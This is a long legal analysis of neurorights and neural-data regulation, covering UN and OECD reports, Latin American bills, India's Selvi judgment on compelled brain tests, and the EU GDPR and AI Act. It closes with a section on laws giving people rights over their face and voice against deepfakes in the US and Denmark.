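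A ban on coercion does not cover recordings that already exist. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) covers the report's presentation to the General Assembly's human rights committee in October, and highlights its warning that governments could obtain data from gaming or wellness headsets, or introduce it as evidence. A prosecutor who gets a recording from the manufacturer does not have to make anyone wear a device. Only the fifth recommendation addresses this, through its limits on retention and sharing. The US statutes offer little help. Vermont's, for example, exempts government bodies.

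"The highest level" of protection also needs a definition. If it means the rules that already apply to medical records, data protection law can provide it by adding neural data to its list of sensitive data. If it means something stricter, states will have to explain why an EEG from a meditation headband deserves more protection than a psychiatrist's notes, which reveal far more.

### The OECD and the European Group on Ethics

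The OECD's paper on neurodata governance, released in October 2026, is about companies more than rights. Two of its policy groups produced it, one made up of privacy officials and digital experts and the other mainly of neurotechnology specialists. They studied 16 firms in six member countries. As LaCasse reported in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the firms generally sort what they hold into four kinds:

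- data that do not come from the body;
- physiological data;
- inferred data, such as a model's conclusions about emotions;
- ancillary data, such as technical information about a device.

Most of the firms did not know how the law classifies neurodata, or how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together. The OECD's recommendations include settling the classification, clarifying which company in a chain is responsible for the data, and agreeing on common data-sharing standards.

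Its analysts think a single set of rules is unlikely to work because firms collect and use the data so differently. They want rules that depend on context and risk. Guterres wants the highest protection for all neural data. Jared Genser, the Neurorights Foundation's outside counsel, told LaCasse that the Foundation wants neural data and the inferences drawn from them treated as sensitive "from the start", and that the UN was converging on this approach. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can make all neural data sensitive by default and still require more of an employer than of a sleep laboratory, as UNESCO's text does.

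Genser also pointed out that the firms had dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority. Sixteen firms are a small sample, and some of them make medical products, so their contact with health regulators is unsurprising. Even so, the finding supports Alegre's view that enforcement is the weak point. New duties will change little if the authority enforcing them has never spoken to the companies. The UK's data protection regulator is among those trying to address this, and plans to consult on guidance about neurodata in early 2027.

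The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks data protection is the wrong frame, or at least too narrow a one. Its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concerns "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, AI models, cloud services and business practices that together collect brain data and turn them into products. The group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape their users' language and preferences.

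Suppose a games company records thousands of players with headsets and trains a model to distinguish attention from boredom. The game then adapts to hold each player's attention, and their reactions become new training data. Every player may have given valid consent, and the company may never sell or leak a recording. Nobody has an obvious individual complaint, but the company has gained a means of influencing people, including new customers who contributed nothing to the model. Data protection law gives each player rights over their own recordings, but deleting one person's recordings, as the Chilean court ordered, normally leaves the trained model unchanged.

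The group accepts that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and asks for regulation proportionate to present and plausible future abilities. Consumer EEG can detect drowsiness but little more, so for now the feedback loop works better with clicks and viewing time, which need no headset. This weakens the case for singling out neurotechnology, but not the case for regulating systems as well as data.

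A second difficulty is that a rule has to bind somebody, and an infrastructure is not a legal person. The group's definition includes manufacturers, cloud providers, model developers and even "institutional arrangements". The group proposes a policy response across many areas of regulation, which leaves open whom each rule would bind. System-wide rules would have to come from regulators, while an individual right lets one person act when regulators do nothing. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement does not address the dispute over new rights. It builds on earlier work on privacy and mental integrity and focuses on what that work leaves out.

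### How far Chile's model has spread

The table compares the main texts from elsewhere with Chile's paragraph, which requires science to serve people, requires the legislature to regulate, and specifically mentions brain activity.

| Place | Text | Does it copy Chile? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Constitutional amendment proposal 29/2023 | No, it protects mental integrity and requires algorithmic transparency | Pending in April 2026 |
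| Brazil | Bills 522/2022 and 2,174/2023 | No, these are ordinary statutes | Pending in April 2026 |
| Argentina | Federal bill of 2025 | No, though it cites Chile's reform | Proposed |
| Misiones, Argentina | Provincial law | Similar subject, but an ordinary statute | Adopted |
| Mexico | Constitutional reform and draft general law | Only in also proposing a constitutional change | Proposed |
| Uruguay | No specific text | No | Existing law applies |
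| Spain | Charter of Digital Rights, 2021 | No, it came first | Published, not binding |

**Brazil** comes closest to Chile's method. A proposed federal amendment would add a clause on mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to article 5 of the Constitution, which lists fundamental rights. The proposal deals partly with AI in general, and Congress has not adopted it. The state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its own constitution in December 2023, but this has limited practical effect because Brazil's Constitution lets only the federal Congress legislate on personal data.

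The two federal bills show one parliament considering both new rights and extensions of existing ones. Bill 2,174/2023 would create a separate statute on the brain, prohibiting forced brain modification, mind reading without consent, unauthorised monitoring and manipulation. Bill 522/2022 would add neural data to the general data protection law, much as the US states did, and a 2024 report from the Chamber's health committee took the same approach.

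*Neurorights*, the 2026 article on law reform in the global South, argues that the second approach is not enough. Brazil's data protection law lets organisations process sensitive data without consent for purposes such as public policy, research and fraud prevention, and these exceptions would apply to neural data if it were added to the list of sensitive data. The law also governs only information, so it does little to protect someone whose brain activity a device has altered. These are good arguments for detailed rules, but not for a constitutional clause, which would leave the exceptions in place until Congress or a court acted on it. The article also presents the Emotiv judgment as proof that ordinary data protection is inadequate for brain data, but the judgment can't prove this because the Supreme Court never decided whether Emotiv had breached Chile's data protection statute.

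**Argentina's** most detailed proposal is the *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), a bill by the deputy Oscar Agost Carreño. Its explanatory statement praises Chile as a pioneer, but its 24 articles resemble the kind of implementing law that Chile has never passed. Consumer devices would need certification before sale. Anyone who develops or uses neurotechnology would have to assess its risks first and would be liable, without proof of fault, for damage, including damage from a wrong inference about someone's mind. Fines could reach 5,000 times the minimum wage.

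The bill defines neurodata to include information that AI has processed, inferred or reconstructed from neural signals, so a headset's stress score would count. Chile's paragraph and Vermont's statute leave open whether such information is covered. The bill also forbids anyone to infer emotions without consent, in an article that does not mention the brain. Read alone, that article would also cover emotions inferred from camera footage, although the opening article limits the law's aim to regulating neurotechnologies.

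Other provisions of the bill go too far. Nobody could sell or transfer neurodata even with the person's consent, a rule that follows Yuste and Goering's comparison with the sale of organs. But people may donate organs, and the bill makes no exception for donating data. Taken literally, it would stop a patient with epilepsy from letting a hospital send their recordings to an outside specialist. The ban on "predictive neuroprofiles" covers predictions about health, so it might also apply to software that warns of a seizure. Colorado's legislators avoided such problems by leaving medicine to health law.

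The bill would bar the state from using neurotechnology in interrogations, criminal investigations and lie detection, even if the suspect agrees, and would void any resulting evidence. Earlier federal proposals in Argentina would have allowed forensic use if a judge authorised it and the person gave informed consent, which is closer to what Guterres recommends. In July 2026 *Neurorights* still described the federal texts as proposals. The province of Misiones has adopted a short law that protects neural activity, neurodata and mental autonomy.

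Mexican senators have proposed a constitutional reform and a general law on neurorights and neurotechnologies, which would connect the subject to health regulation, cybersecurity and criminal law. Proposing both at once might avoid Chile's problem of a constitutional promise without a statute, but it could also mean that neither passes. *Neurorights* calls the Mexican debate "still embryonic".

**Uruguay** has taken no comparable step. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo, who compare it with Chile, name no Uruguayan neurorights statute, bill or judgment. They rely instead on article 72 of its Constitution, under which the listed rights do not exclude others "inherent in the human personality". A judge could use this clause to recognise mental privacy without an amendment. A 2008 data protection law also lets people go to court to see, correct or delete information about themselves, so under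 the law as written, a Uruguayan in Girardi's position could have demanded the same deletion that he won.

**Spain**'s government published its Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021, three months before Chile's amendment became law. Radu notes that the charter includes neurorights among citizens' rights in the digital age. The charter is not binding, so Spaniards must still rely on ordinary legislation and EU law.

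Neither *Neurorights* nor Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo describe any judgment on a neurorights provision other than Girardi's. Outside Chile, people have had little law to rely on, since most of the texts are proposals. Legislators elsewhere have used Chile's example to argue for acting, and then drafted more detailed texts. This is reasonable, since Chile's own implementing bill is still pending.

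### Agreement on data, disagreement on rights

International bodies now largely agree on how to treat neural data. The Inter-American Declaration of Principles, which the Organization of American States published in 2023, classifies them as sensitive personal data and requires express consent. The UN privacy rapporteur and UN Secretary-General António Guterres take the same view, and UNESCO asks for strict safeguards. They also agree that nobody should be subjected to neurotechnology against their will. Support is growing for covering inferences as well. UNESCO includes data from any source that could reveal mental states, while the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee defines neurodata to include inferences drawn from them. The Committee's definition is narrower and would exclude, for example, data from a camera.

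None of the UN texts, including UNESCO's, declares a standalone right. Radu reports that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee both concluded that states should adapt existing human rights instead of creating new ones. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, is still considering the question. Its *Neurotechnologies* page lists a 2022 round table on whether new rights are needed, an October 2025 analysis of the existing European framework by Andorno, who had co-proposed four new rights in 2017, and the report of a further workshop in March 2026.

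Support for separate neurorights is strongest in Latin America. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, a regional assembly whose texts do not bind states, issued a *Model Law on Neurorights* in 2023. The Inter-American Declaration also names "neurocognitive integrity" as a separate principle. Even so, the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page describes its UN work as an effort to set global standards and "clarify and further interpret international law".

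The remaining dispute is over how much an interpretation can add before it amounts to a new right. The Advisory Committee wants standards that would give freedom of thought a content no court has yet given it, and it suspects that existing privacy rules may not protect brain data adequately. Calling this a clarification would spare governments from negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, could provide it by revising its 1993 general comment on article 18. Such comments carry weight but do not bind states, so a government could reject the new reading more easily than a treaty it had ratified.

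## Protecting the mind through existing rights in India and the European Union

India and the European Union restrict what others may do with a person's brain signals, though neither has created a neuroright. In India, the Supreme Court's judgment in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* (5 May 2010), usually known as *Selvi*, stopped the police from forcing brain-wave tests on anyone. The judges relied on constitutional provisions that mention neither brains nor technology. In the EU, the restrictions come from general legislation on personal data and, since 2025, on AI.

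### The tests before the Indian court

The appeals concerned three techniques. In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects sodium pentothal, a drug that lowers inhibitions, and investigators question the half-conscious suspect. A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and skin resistance while the suspect answers questions. In the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, or BEAP, an examiner presents words or pictures connected with the crime, mixed with irrelevant ones, and uses EEG to look for the P300, a wave that appears when the brain recognises something as significant or surprising. If the murder weapon produces a P300 and an unrelated kitchen knife doesn't, the examiner infers that the suspect knows the weapon.

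The judges pointed out that a suspect might know about the weapon without having used it. The suspect might have read about it in a newspaper, heard about it from a careless investigator, or watched the murder as a bystander.

Police had tested suspects and witnesses without their consent, and lower courts had allowed it. One court reasoned that a person undergoing an EEG test gives no verbal answers and so cannot be testifying. The government also argued that the tests caused no bodily harm, that investigators would use the results only to find leads, and that brain tests were a milder alternative to the beatings for which Indian police are notorious.

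### How the judges reached a brain wave

Article 20(3) of India's Constitution provides that no accused person shall be "compelled to be a witness against himself". In *Kathi Kalu Oghad* (1961), the Supreme Court defined being a witness as conveying personal knowledge in speech or writing. Police could therefore compel a suspect to give fingerprints, which convey no such knowledge. Brain waves are neither speech nor writing, so the government had a reasonable argument that they should be treated like fingerprints.

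The judges answered that people can convey knowledge without words, for instance by nodding or pointing. They said the wording of the 1961 judgment should not settle the matter, because scientists developed brain tests later, and they considered the consequence of the test instead. An examiner who reads a P300 learns something from the subject's mind that investigators could not otherwise have learned, whereas a blood sample is the same whatever the person knows. The results were therefore "personal testimony", and the state could not compel them. Bublitz recommends this way of reading existing rights, called evolutive interpretation, in place of neurorights.

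A 2005 amendment to the criminal procedure code lets doctors use reasonable force to examine arrested people by "modern and scientific techniques including DNA profiling and such other tests". Government lawyers argued that "such other tests" included the three techniques, and they could cite cases in which Indian courts had applied old statutes to new inventions. The judges rejected this argument because, under a standard legal rule, general words at the end of a list are interpreted in light of the items before them, and everything on this list was a bodily substance such as blood or hair.

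This part of the judgment deserves more attention in debates about neurorights. If the judges had read those three words as broadly as they read article 20(3), they would have given the police a statutory power to test people by force. Extending existing law can enlarge the state's powers as easily as a person's rights, depending on which text judges are willing to read broadly.

Article 20(3) helps only people who risk criminal charges, so the judges turned to article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. Earlier courts had derived a right to privacy from it. The judges distinguished physical privacy, which statutes on arrest and search allow the police to invade, from the privacy of a person's mental processes, which no statute allowed them to invade. They quoted a Canadian judge who in 1979 had described police hypnosis of a teenage murder suspect as an intrusion on "the privacy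 of his own mind".

The judges found two further breaches. They held that compulsory testing was cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, drawing on the UN Convention against Torture, which India had signed but not ratified. They also held that it undermined a fair trial, because a lawyer's advice is of little use to a client who cannot control the answers.

Finally, the government argued that terrorism could justify compulsory tests, for example when a captive knows where a bomb is. The judges held that courts had no power to create exceptions to these rights. They also doubted that the tests would be quick enough to help, since a skilled examiner needs time to prepare them and interpret the results. They did not believe that police would keep the tests for the most serious crimes, because figures before the court showed that investigators used them for all kinds of offences. They concluded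 that nobody should be forced to undergo the tests, "whether in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise".

### What consent still allows

Voluntary tests remained lawful. The judges adopted safeguards that the National Human Rights Commission had written for polygraphs in 2000. The person must have a lawyer, and a magistrate must record the consent after considering the length of detention and the nature of the interrogation. An independent body, such as a hospital, must carry out the test.

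Even when a suspect consents to a test, Indian courts cannot admit the results, but they can admit evidence that the police find with the help of those results. For example, if a consenting suspect reveals under narcoanalysis where he buried a knife, the trial court can admit the knife but not his statement. Investigators therefore have a good reason to keep asking for consent.

The judgment contains a strong case against letting suspects consent to the tests at all. In ordinary questioning a suspect can stop answering at any point, but someone who agrees to a test loses control of the responses once it begins. The judges also foresaw that poor suspects without legal advice might agree because of threats or a false promise of release. The Human Rights Commission had distinguished volunteering from "being asked to volunteer". The judges excluded the test results because of the loss of control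 and left the magistrate to deal with pressure on suspects.

### Testing after the judgment

In August 2010, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2010) told Parliament that the court had required strict adherence to the Commission's guidelines. State laboratories continued to use a newer test, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS).

ThePrint's *Police used brain forensics in 700 cases*, a reprint of a 2025 investigation for the journal *Science*, describes how BEOS works. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to short first-person phrases such as "I took a knife". Software then looks for signs of "experiential knowledge", meaning that the person took part in the event and did not just hear about it. Police have used BEOS in at least 700 investigations since the early 2000s, some of them before *Selvi*.

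The evidence for BEOS is poor. Its maker, the Bengaluru company Axxonet, most often cites a study of 110 participants, about half of whom staged a theft from a piggy bank while the rest only learned the facts. The test identified about 90% of the thieves and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. No peer-reviewed journal has published the study, and its volunteers were in a very different situation from a murder suspect questioned years after the event. In 2008 a government-appointed committee of neuroscientists found that irrelevant phrases were as likely as relevant ones to produce the telltale signal. The committee recommended that courts not accept BEOS as evidence, and a few months later the Directorate of Forensic Science disbanded the committee.

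*Selvi* names BEAP but not BEOS, although ThePrint reports that the ruling covers both. The reasoning readily extends to BEOS, which also infers what a person knows from a bodily response. The judges also remarked that lie detection by brain scanner raises the same legal questions.

The consent rule protects people when judges apply it. *Abhishek Ghosalkar Murder Case* (Joshi, 2026) reports that a Mumbai court let investigators give polygraphs to two witnesses who had agreed in writing, but refused to let them test a third man who had declined. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled that a complainant cannot force a test on an accused person who has refused one (Thapliyal, 2026, *Complainant Can't Force Unwilling Accused To Undergo Narco Test*). ThePrint also found that several courts had reversed earlier decisions because police had tested suspects without proper consent.

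Other judges have ignored the rule. In November 2023 the Patna High Court, hearing a bail application from a man whose wife had disappeared, accepted a police officer's assurance that she would have all the accused undergo narcoanalysis. The Supreme Court of India set that order aside nineteen months later in *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar* (2025), holding that the plan directly contravened *Selvi*. It added that a conviction cannot be based solely on even a voluntary test, or on what police discover through one. In *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, Pachauri (2025) asks how the High Court could have justified its order when the law was so clear.

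Test results also reach judges through bail hearings, where the rules of evidence are looser. ThePrint describes a 2018 case in which a Gujarat judge released a headmaster accused of raping a seven-year-old pupil. The judge wrote that he had been able to reach a conclusion only because of the three tests, including BEOS. The Supreme Court later overturned the release. In another case, a man stayed in custody after a BEOS test done seven years after the crime pointed to his guilt. The Supreme Court has itself been inconsistent. In 2023 it sent murder suspects to trial and criticised the order discharging them for not considering that such tests pointed to their guilt.

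In August 2026, three men accused over the leak of India's medical entrance examination applied for a polygraph and a BEAP test to "demonstrate their bona fides", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test* (2026). Federal investigators objected that the accused had no right to dictate the investigation, as Hindustan Times' *NEET paper leak* (2026) reported, and the court refused the application. *Amlesh Kumar* had already held that an accused person may seek a voluntary test when presenting a defence at trial but has no absolute right to one.

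### A failure of the right or of its enforcement

The Patna order was a failure of enforcement, because the court disregarded a clear right. Correcting the error took an appeal to the country's highest court, and someone with less determined lawyers might have been given the test long before then.

The bail cases are harder to classify. *Selvi* keeps test results out of evidence, but the right is incomplete at the bail stage because a judge deciding on bail isn't conducting a trial and may think the exclusion doesn't apply. The Supreme Court could close this gap with one sentence in a judgment, but its conduct in 2023 suggests it hasn't made up its mind.

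Neither more enforcement nor a broader right against compulsion would protect a suspect who willingly takes an unreliable test. *Selvi* protects the choice whether to take part, but it does not help an innocent person who volunteers in good faith and "fails". India has neither a body that checks forensic methods before police use them nor the independent scientific review that the UN Secretary-General recommends before a court admits such evidence. The 2008 committee did roughly that job, but it could not compel anyone to follow its findings.

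A neuroright would not have helped either, and could have done harm if it had included the exception for court-ordered scans that Ienca and Andorno left open. In *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, Díaz Soto and Borbón (2022) invoke the principle of non-regression, under which states may expand human rights protection but not reduce it, and warn that neurorights with such exceptions could become "ambiguous clauses for the punitive power of the State". They would rather rely on human dignity, which they believe cannot be balanced against other interests, and let defendants use brain evidence with informed consent. The Indian judges had already taken a similar approach.

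*Selvi* gives less protection to people who buy consumer headsets. The judges noted that companies might one day use brain responses for market research or to rank students and employees, but no such case was before them. Srivastava (2026), in *Neuro-Privacy And Indian Constitution*, asks whether Indian law should class data from consumer headbands as sensitive. India's 2023 data protection statute has no separate category for sensitive data, so special protection for neural data would require either a new category or a court willing to build on the privacy part of *Selvi*.

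### Brain data under the GDPR

A headset buyer is better protected in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets that phrase broadly. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case that Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite, the court held that a candidate's examination answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. By the same reasoning, a program's inference that a headset user is "stressed" should also be personal data.

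Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues warn that anonymous brain recordings may become identifiable. Something similar happened with stored tissue samples, which nobody could trace to a patient without a name on the label until genetic testing turned them into personal data. The GDPR applies if a person is identifiable when an organisation processes the data, even if they were not identifiable when it collected the data, so an old EEG archive could come under the regulation as decoders improve.

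A company needs one of the legal grounds in article 6 of the GDPR to process any personal data. It may rely on consent, or on its "legitimate interests" if the person's interests do not outweigh them. The person can see the data, object to their use and, in many circumstances, have them erased. A European in Girardi's position could have asked for deletion under article 17 and complained to a regulator if the company refused.

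Article 9 adds stricter rules for special categories of data, which companies may process only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Neural data are not on the list. They can qualify in three ways:

- **As health data**, if they reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. A hospital's EEG clearly does, and so, very probably, does a wellness headset that reports signs of anxiety.
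- **As biometric data**, but only if a company processes them to identify someone uniquely. A headset that unlocks itself by recognising its owner's brain rhythms would qualify. Most headsets do nothing of the kind, which is the same difficulty that Colorado's identification condition creates.
- **As data revealing another listed characteristic**, such as political opinions or sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes indirect disclosure, in a Lithuanian case where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's orientation.

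Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite research suggesting that neurotechnology can already identify a person's age, sex and sexual orientation. They regard reading thoughts or predicting intentions as closer to science fiction or, at best, laboratory research.

A gaming headset might measure concentration so that the player can lift an object on the screen, and the company might store each player's recordings to build a profile of how quickly their attention fades. Article 9 would not apply, because the profile does not reveal illness, beliefs or sexual orientation, or identify the player by their brain rhythms. The company could claim a legitimate interest in improving its game and keep the profile without the player's consent, and the player could only object afterwards.

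A regulator who treated every raw EEG as health data because it could reveal epilepsy to a neurologist would also have to treat a photograph of someone wearing glasses as health data. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with technology that allows unique identification. Interpreters might still bring neural data under article 9, as they once did with genetic data, but the article's list is closed, so a court would have to fit neural data into an existing category. Amending the list to include neural data would be simpler and more certain.

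The gap matters less than it seems, because the general rules on personal data also offer some protection. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software to estimate customers' emotions from recorded calls and decide whom to call back. The bank had not properly informed its customers or let them object. The authority did not need article 9 or any right specific to the mind to impose the fine. But it had to find out what the bank was doing, which would be harder with a small headset company abroad.

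### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain uses of AI regardless of consent. Two of these prohibitions, both in article 5, relate to the mind and have applied since 2 February 2025.

One concerns manipulation. It bans selling or using an AI system that works through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The preamble mentions brain–machine interfaces as a possible means, but unlike Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity, the ban does not depend on direct access to neural signals. A game that adapts to its players' brain signals to keep them playing another half-hour would probably fall outside the ban, unless someone could show that the lost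 sleep or money amounted to significant harm.

The other ban prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data but, unlike the GDPR, does not require that the data identify someone. The ban therefore covers an employer that uses AI to infer staff emotions from an EEG headset, a muscle-sensing wristband or a camera, whereas the US state laws treat these devices differently from one another.

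Stress is a borderline case, since the AI Act's preamble lists emotions such as anger and excitement but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. In guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind courts, the European Commission said that general monitoring of stress levels at work does not fall under the safety exception. A haulage firm may still use headsets to detect drowsy drivers, because fatigue counts as a physical state.

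Outside workplaces and schools, the Act is much more permissive. A shop may use emotion recognition on its customers if it informs them and follows the rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply. AI lie detectors used by police are also on the high-risk list. So the Act does not itself prohibit the kind of test that *Selvi* stopped Indian police from imposing, and a European suspect must rely on national criminal procedure and the right to a fair trial.

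Fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, became available only in August 2025, six months after the bans took effect. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by the same date, and many missed it. During those first six months, the GDPR was the more practical way to act against an employer who scanned employees' faces for boredom.

Both bans impose duties on those who sell or use AI systems, including public bodies, but create no new individual right. An employee can complain to the national authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions under a separate directive, but the Act does not entitle the employee to compensation or a court order.

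### The two cases against the four questions

The table shows what each measure lets a person demand, who enforces it and how long it took, measured from the first of the *Selvi* appeals for India and from the Commission's proposal for the EU.

| Measure | What a person can demand | Of whom | Main enforcer | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selvi* | Not to undergo a test | Police, prosecutors and courts | Judges | About six years |
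| GDPR | Access, erasure, an end to some uses | Almost anyone holding the data | Data protection authorities and courts | Over six years |
| AI Act bans | An investigation, by complaining | Sellers and users of AI systems | National authorities | Under four years |

The Indian and European timelines are less alike than they look. The GDPR took six years for reasons unrelated to brains, and it was already law when cheap headsets spread. In India, investigators kept running brain tests while appeals from people who objected to them were pending. Suspects in the 2006 Mumbai train bombings underwent repeated narcoanalysis, polygraphs and BEOS. One of them, Abdul Wahid Shaikh, whom a court acquitted in 2015, says the authorities sometimes tested him by force.

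Each measure has a drawback. Under *Selvi*, investigators lose whatever a compelled test might have revealed, which is little if the tests don't work but would be more if they improved. The GDPR gives companies that want to avoid article 9 a reason to describe their products as entertainment and not mention health. The AI Act's emotion ban might stop a school from trying software that detects distress in pupils, unless the software qualified for the medical exception.

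A neuroright would not have changed the outcome for the forced test, since the Indian judges reached an absolute ban without one. It could have changed the outcome for the gaming headset, but the player would need only a law that lists neural data as sensitive data, as Vermont's and Connecticut's already do. The hardest case is a person whose feelings a company infers from a camera in a shop or a voice on the telephone. The GDPR gives that person a right to object, if they ever find out, and a neuroright limited to brain activity would not protect them any further.

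## Rights over one's face and voice in response to deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered so that a real person convincingly appears to say or do something they never said or did. People use deepfakes to clone singers' voices, impersonate relatives on the phone and make pornography of women who never posed for it. Legislators have responded by drafting new rights, as they did with neurotechnology. But the law has protected faces and voices for more than a century, so what a new right adds is easier to see here than with neurotechnology.

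### What older law already covers

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The judges found no right to privacy in existing law. A year later the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, which would have covered a case like hers.

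Courts in other states went on to develop a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and they have applied it to imitations. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A Californian statute protected only Midler's actual voice, but the judges held that deliberately copying a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was a wrong under the state's common law. That ruling would clearly cover an AI clone of such a voice in a car advertisement. The right varies from state to state, though, and usually depends on a commercial use, so it usually wouldn't cover a pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate without selling anything.

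European personality rights are less commercial. A 1907 German statute requires a person's consent before anyone distributes their portrait, whether or not money is involved. It followed a scandal over two photographers who broke into the room where Bismarck lay dead to photograph his body. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes European rights in voice and image as non-transferable, mainly defensive and only partly commercial.

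Defamation law deals with false statements that damage a reputation, so it often doesn't apply to deepfakes. Cloning a singer's voice for a pleasant new song doesn't damage the singer's reputation, and a pornographic deepfake labelled as AI-generated can humiliate the woman it depicts without stating anything false about her.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a recognisable face or voice is personal data even if software synthesised it. Someone who posts a deepfake publicly online can't rely on the exemption for household activities. The victim can demand that it be erased, subject to exceptions for journalism, art and free expression.

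Most victims of a malicious deepfake already have some legal claim, at least in Europe. But the uploader may be anonymous or abroad, and a lawsuit takes months while a video spreads in hours. The US Congress addressed this problem for sexual images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), an EU guide for small businesses, platforms must remove an intimate image published without consent, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid notice. Other governments have also acted without creating a right for the person depicted. France made it a crime to circulate an AI-generated imitation of someone without their consent unless it is obviously artificial or labeled as such. China requires providers to label synthetic content.

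### Tennessee and the federal bill

Tennessee has protected names and likenesses by statute since 1984, when the estate of Elvis Presley was fighting for control of his image. The ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since 1 July 2024, added voice to that statute. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Colorado likewise protected neural data by adding it to an existing law.

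The act also makes more people liable. Anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person has not authorised it can be sued, even if they are not advertising anything. So can anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to imitate a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. A fan who uploads an unauthorised song in a cloned voice for free would probably not have been liable under the 1984 statute but can be sued under the new one.

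The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right throughout the United States. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as a new federal intellectual property right that would let every individual control the use of their likeness in digital replicas. People and companies that produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill, with substitute text, on 18 June 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (*NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a House version. The bill is not yet law and faces the same January deadline as the MIND Act on neural data.

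Although the committee was unanimous, Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns under the First Amendment, and that Alex Padilla pointed to the bill's obligations for digital platforms. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a Californian law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. No law on brain recordings has met a similar objection, because selling somebody's EEG is not political commentary.

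### Denmark's amendment

The Danish parliament, the Folketing, had not passed its deepfake law when the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill on 8 October 2026, although press coverage has often described Denmark as the country that gave people copyright in their own faces. The government had already missed two planned starting dates, 31 March 2026 in a consultation draft published by the Folketing and 1 July in the draft that Denmark notified to the European Commission. Stampe hopes the law will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

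The amendment would add two protections to the Copyright Act. The first would prohibit publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, such as their appearance or voice, without consent. The consultation draft extends it to everyone, including foreigners. The second is for performers and would prohibit making "realistic, digitally generated imitations" of an artist's performance available to the public without the artist's consent (draft clause translated in Teilmann-Lock, 2025). Both protections would last until 50 years after the person's death.

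Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of those in power would remain lawful, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports a similar exception in the October bill. The think tank Justitia had warned during the consultation that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. A committee member then raised this concern with the minister in a written question recorded by the Folketinget. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and expects the courts to draw it. She told reporters that somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking, and that it felt like a violation even though it might be labelled satire.

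The bill is mainly meant to get imitations removed quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content, and national law decides much of what is illegal. Once Danish law prohibits an imitation, the person depicted can report it as illegal content. Denmark's culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) explained in the political agreement of June 2025 that regulators could fine a platform that ignored such a notice. It also acknowledged that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video removed there could still be visible in other countries.

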